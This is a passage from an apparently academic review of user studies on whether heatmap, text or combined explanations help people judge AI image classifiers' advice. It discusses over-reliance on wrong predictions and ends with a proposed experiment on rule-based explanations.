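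The researchers chose the images so that the advice was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists decided which advice was right, and they rated each explanation from 1 to 7 according to how much correct clinical information it contained. Right advice can come with a poor explanation, for instance if the text points to the wrong part of the lung. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating, which gives four cases:

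| | Advice is wrong | Advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation is mostly incorrect | "revealing": it exposes the error | "confusing": it casts doubt on good advice |
| Explanation is mostly correct | "misleading": it lends support to the error | "convincing": it supports good advice |

Accuracy across all cases was about the same for the four formats, but it differed when right and wrong advice were analyzed separately. When the advice was wrong, people who had only the text relied too much on the AI. They were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than with both text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with only the heatmap. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, accuracy with text alone was 5.7 points higher than with both. People agreed with the AI in 67.3% of cases when they had only the text, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other formats.

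When the advice was wrong, accuracy with both formats was only about one point higher than with the heatmap alone. Adding a heatmap therefore removed the harm caused by over-reliance on the text, but the text added little protection against wrong advice.

The combination had a clearer advantage in the "revealing" and "convincing" cases, where the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. The published differences imply these accuracies:

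| Format | Accuracy when explanation and advice matched |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 77.3% |
| Heatmap | 79.1% |
| Text | 76.5% |
| Both | 83.6% |

In the other two cases, explanations tended to lower accuracy, which fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps and by 3.9 points with both formats. The second drop just missed statistical significance.

Several of these effects disappeared when the researchers corrected for the many comparisons they had made, but the advantage of the combination in the matched cases remained. The radiologists rated each format separately, so an X-ray could count as matched for the heatmap but not for the text. The accuracies in the table may therefore come from somewhat different images. Only about 24 X-rays had wrong advice, and most of these had poor explanations, so the finding that good written explanations made people 10.1 points more likely to accept wrong advice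 depends on a handful of images.

Participants' preferences mostly did not predict these results. They liked text best and heatmaps least, and they estimated that the "model" with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both gave equally good advice.

### Adding a narrative to a heatmap

In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) found that people accepted more of an AI model's wrong predictions when a text accompanied the heatmap. Participants classified dog breeds with the model's help, sometimes with a Grad-CAM heatmap and sometimes with the heatmap and a narrative by GPT-4o. The narrative made them more confident, especially when the model was right, but not more accurate overall. Kayser and colleagues' results, by contrast, suggest that adding a text to a heatmap does no harm.

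The difference may be due to where the text came from. The X-ray explanations imitated radiologists, who often write that a shadow "may represent" pneumonia. A language model describing a heatmap can always find a plausible reason for the label, as GPT-4o did for the French fries next to the cheeseburger. Expertise may also matter, since few people can tell similar dog breeds apart well enough to reject a wrong answer.

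Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, provide evidence on both points, although they did not test a combination. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI prediction, or in the opposite order. The prediction was right for ten of the photographs and wrong for two. Different groups received different explanations, and the table shows how the AI's help changed their accuracy in percentage points:

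| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the prediction and its confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The heatmap barely changed how people used the AI's prediction, but the text increased the prediction's influence whether it was right or wrong. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw text were 4.8 points more accurate when the AI was right and 6.5 points less accurate when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, text would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)). But average accuracy can hide serious harm, because a missed melanoma matters more than an unnecessary visit to a doctor.

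Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease. Wrong AI predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them, and the researchers conclude that expertise protected them. That is plausible, since medical students on the same task followed the AI more often. But without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy by much.

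### Predicting what the model will answer

These experiments measure whether people judge the picture correctly, but an explanation should also help them understand the classifier. In *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025), Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues tested this with a CNN that sorts faces by emotion. They divided 280 people into seven groups. Three groups received explanations based on facial action units, visible muscle movements such as a wrinkled nose or parted lips. The first of these groups read a list of the movements, the second saw outlines of the moving parts of the face, and the third received both. Other groups received heatmaps from LIME or one of two similar methods, and one group received no explanation.

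After studying 14 examples with the network's answers, participants looked at 28 new faces without seeing its answers. For each face, they chose the emotion they saw and the emotion they thought the network would choose. The network was wrong about half of the faces.

The list significantly improved people's predictions of the network, both alone and with outlines, but none of the purely visual explanations did. The list with outlines also beat the outlines alone. Nahulanthran and colleagues conclude that the combination is better than either format by itself, but they report no significant difference between the combination and the list, so their results show only that adding words to a picture helped.

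The researchers also measured appropriate trust. Trust was appropriate if the participant gave the same answer to both questions for a face that the network classified correctly, or different answers for a face it misclassified. The network misclassified half of the faces, so someone who always trusted it or always distrusted it would score 50%. The list, the outlines and the combination all raised appropriate trust by about the same amount compared with no explanation.

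Participants may have made better predictions simply because the list of muscle movements revealed the CNN's answer. A second network detected these movements, and one of its inputs was the emotion that the CNN had predicted. A participant who reads "nose wrinkled" may therefore guess "disgust" without having learned anything about how the CNN works. CoReX has a similar weakness, because its facts depend partly on the class score. A stricter test would remove the explanations before people make their predictions.

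### Charts, text and speech

*Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) compared more formats, but used charts instead of heatmaps. Its 375 participants each rated the credibility of four claims from fact-checking websites on a scale from 1 to 100. An answer was correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale, so random guesses would be correct about 25% of the time.

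| Format | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No help | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 49.6% |
| Charts and speech | 55.3% |
| Speech | 55.6% |

Combining charts with text or speech gave higher accuracy than charts alone, but almost the same accuracy as text or speech alone. With about 250 answers per group, the 2.4-point gap between text alone and text with charts could easily be due to chance.

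The researchers built every explanation from the correct answer, so participants who followed the system were always right and the experiment could not detect over-reliance. The group without help did not see the system's verdict either, so its low score does not show how much an explanation adds to a prediction. The text and speech explanations also began by stating the verdict in words, which may be the main reason they worked better than the charts.

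### Why the results differ

Xu and colleagues attribute the influence of text to its fluency. They argue that people have to interpret a heatmap, whereas a well-written paragraph gives them a complete story that feels like understanding. Their data fit this account. When the AI was right, people followed it more often with text than with a heatmap, even if dermatologists had rated the text as poor. In the X-ray experiment, too, explanation quality affected people's accuracy less with text than with heatmaps. But neither experiment tested the account directly by giving people the same facts in both fluent and clumsy wording.

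Fluent text can also help readers. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave physicians a language model's diagnoses of radiology cases. Step-by-step explanations raised the physicians' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points compared with the diagnosis alone, and by 9.7 points compared with a list of possible diagnoses. The steps seem to have helped physicians find and correct errors. An explanation may be safer when it sets out separate claims that a knowledgeable reader can check.

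The amount of information also matters, but mainly if the second format contains something new. Robbemond and colleagues' charts repeated the numbers in the text and added nothing measurable. A heatmap next to an X-ray report is a partly independent source, so the two can disagree. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people were more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflicted. When both explanations were wrong, they doubly misled people. Kayser and colleagues found that when people rightly rejected the AI's advice, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful, which also suggests that heatmaps can serve as a warning.

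Workload explains the results less well. In the X-ray experiment, the average decision took 36.0 seconds without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. The combination did best in the matched cases, but it should have done badly if reading and comparing had overloaded people. However, adding a heatmap to the text took only 0.3 seconds more, which suggests that people glanced at the heatmap instead of comparing it with each sentence. The researchers measured decision time but did not measure mental effort.

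The correctness of the explanation accounts for more of the pattern than any other factor. Explanations helped when correct ones accompanied right advice and incorrect ones accompanied wrong advice. They hurt in the other cases, and these losses cancel out the gains, so the overall averages show little effect. Designers can't simply aim for better explanations, because a factually correct explanation of a wrong answer makes the error more persuasive.

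### Whether people notice a wrong relation

A rule can name the right parts but give the wrong relation between them, an error that a paragraph about an X-ray usually doesn't make. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, investigated whether people notice such errors. She showed 33 people photographs of railway scenes that a simulated AI had labelled as dangerous or not dangerous. Each label came with a concept, shown as small pictures of what the AI had supposedly recognised.

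Suppose the scene shows children playing football next to the tracks. A precise concept would show other children playing football next to tracks. Müller compared this with four kinds of mismatch:

- various activities, all next to tracks (a generalisation)
- the same wrong activity in every picture, next to tracks
- football, but in varying positions relative to the tracks
- pictures that share only a surface feature, such as clothing

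Being next to the tracks makes the scene dangerous, so Müller expected people to rate the generalisation as highly as the precise concept. But they rated it lower, about the same as the wrong activity. They were very sensitive to errors in the relation to the tracks.

The sensitivity is encouraging for relational rules, but people already know that railway tracks are dangerous. A pathologist may have no such expectation about whether one kind of tissue should lie above another. The poor rating of generalisations suggests a use for rules. Viewers have to work out what a set of pictures has in common, whereas a rule can specify that a person is next to the tracks without specifying the activity. Müller's study used no verbal explanations, so it doesn't show whether such rules would help.

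### What carries over to learned rules

Text explanations make people more willing to follow a classifier, whether or not it is right, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to CoReX. The effect may be weaker for CoReX because its sentences are stiffer than GPT-4o's. But its rules contain no hedges such as "maybe", and readers could mistake this for certainty.

The benefit of adding a heatmap is less likely to apply fully to rules about a classifier. In the X-ray experiment, an explanation was correct if it was true of the patient, but a rule about a classifier has to be true of the classifier, which no radiologist can judge by looking at the image. The heatmap can expose only some false rules. If a rule says the network relied on the spout and the heatmap leaves the spout blank, the viewer has a reason to doubt the rule. But if the network relied on the spout and the handle and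 ignored their arrangement, the heatmap highlights both parts and appears to confirm a false rule about their arrangement.

In CoReX, the heatmaps and the rule come from the same relevance scores. An error in these scores can affect both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

### The missing experiment

No study named here gives people an ILP rule, a heatmap or both and measures their decisions on a task where the arrangement of parts determines the class. Such an experiment would need a network whose basis for classifying images is known. Researchers could train two networks, as in the black-border experiment by Achtibat and colleagues. One would be trained to rely on the arrangement and the other on a shortcut, such as where a single part lies in the picture. Researchers could then use rearranged test images to confirm that each network relies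 on the intended feature. The class could be invented, like the Bamberg graves.

Four groups would receive no explanation, a heatmap, a rule in words, or both. Some explanations would be false on purpose, in ways that differ in how easily a viewer could detect them:

| Fault | What could reveal it to someone who sees both |
|---|---|
| The rule names a part that the network ignores | the heatmap leaves that part blank |
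| The rule reverses a relation | the picture itself shows the opposite |
| The rule gives a relation that holds in the picture but that the network ignores | nothing in the picture or the heatmap |
| The rule and the heatmap both point to the same wrong part | nothing in either explanation |

If the heatmap protects people by exposing contradictions, the group that sees both formats should do better than the rule-only group on the first fault, but not on the last two. If the heatmap only makes people more cautious about the AI, the group that sees both should accept fewer false rules of every kind, and also fewer true ones.

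Participants would do two tasks. In the first, they would decide whether to accept the network's answer, which would be wrong for some images. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a design that would suit this task, showing people the AI's prediction and its explanation in separate stages. Recording participants' decisions before and after each stage would show how much the explanation changes them beyond the effect of the prediction. In the second task, participants would predict the network's answers for new images without seeing an explanation, which would test Michie's ultra-strong criterion.

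Researchers would need roughly 700 independent judgments in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 77% to 83%, which is about the size of the best result for X-rays. In practice they would need more, because one person's judgments tend to be similar, and more still to study each kind of fault separately.
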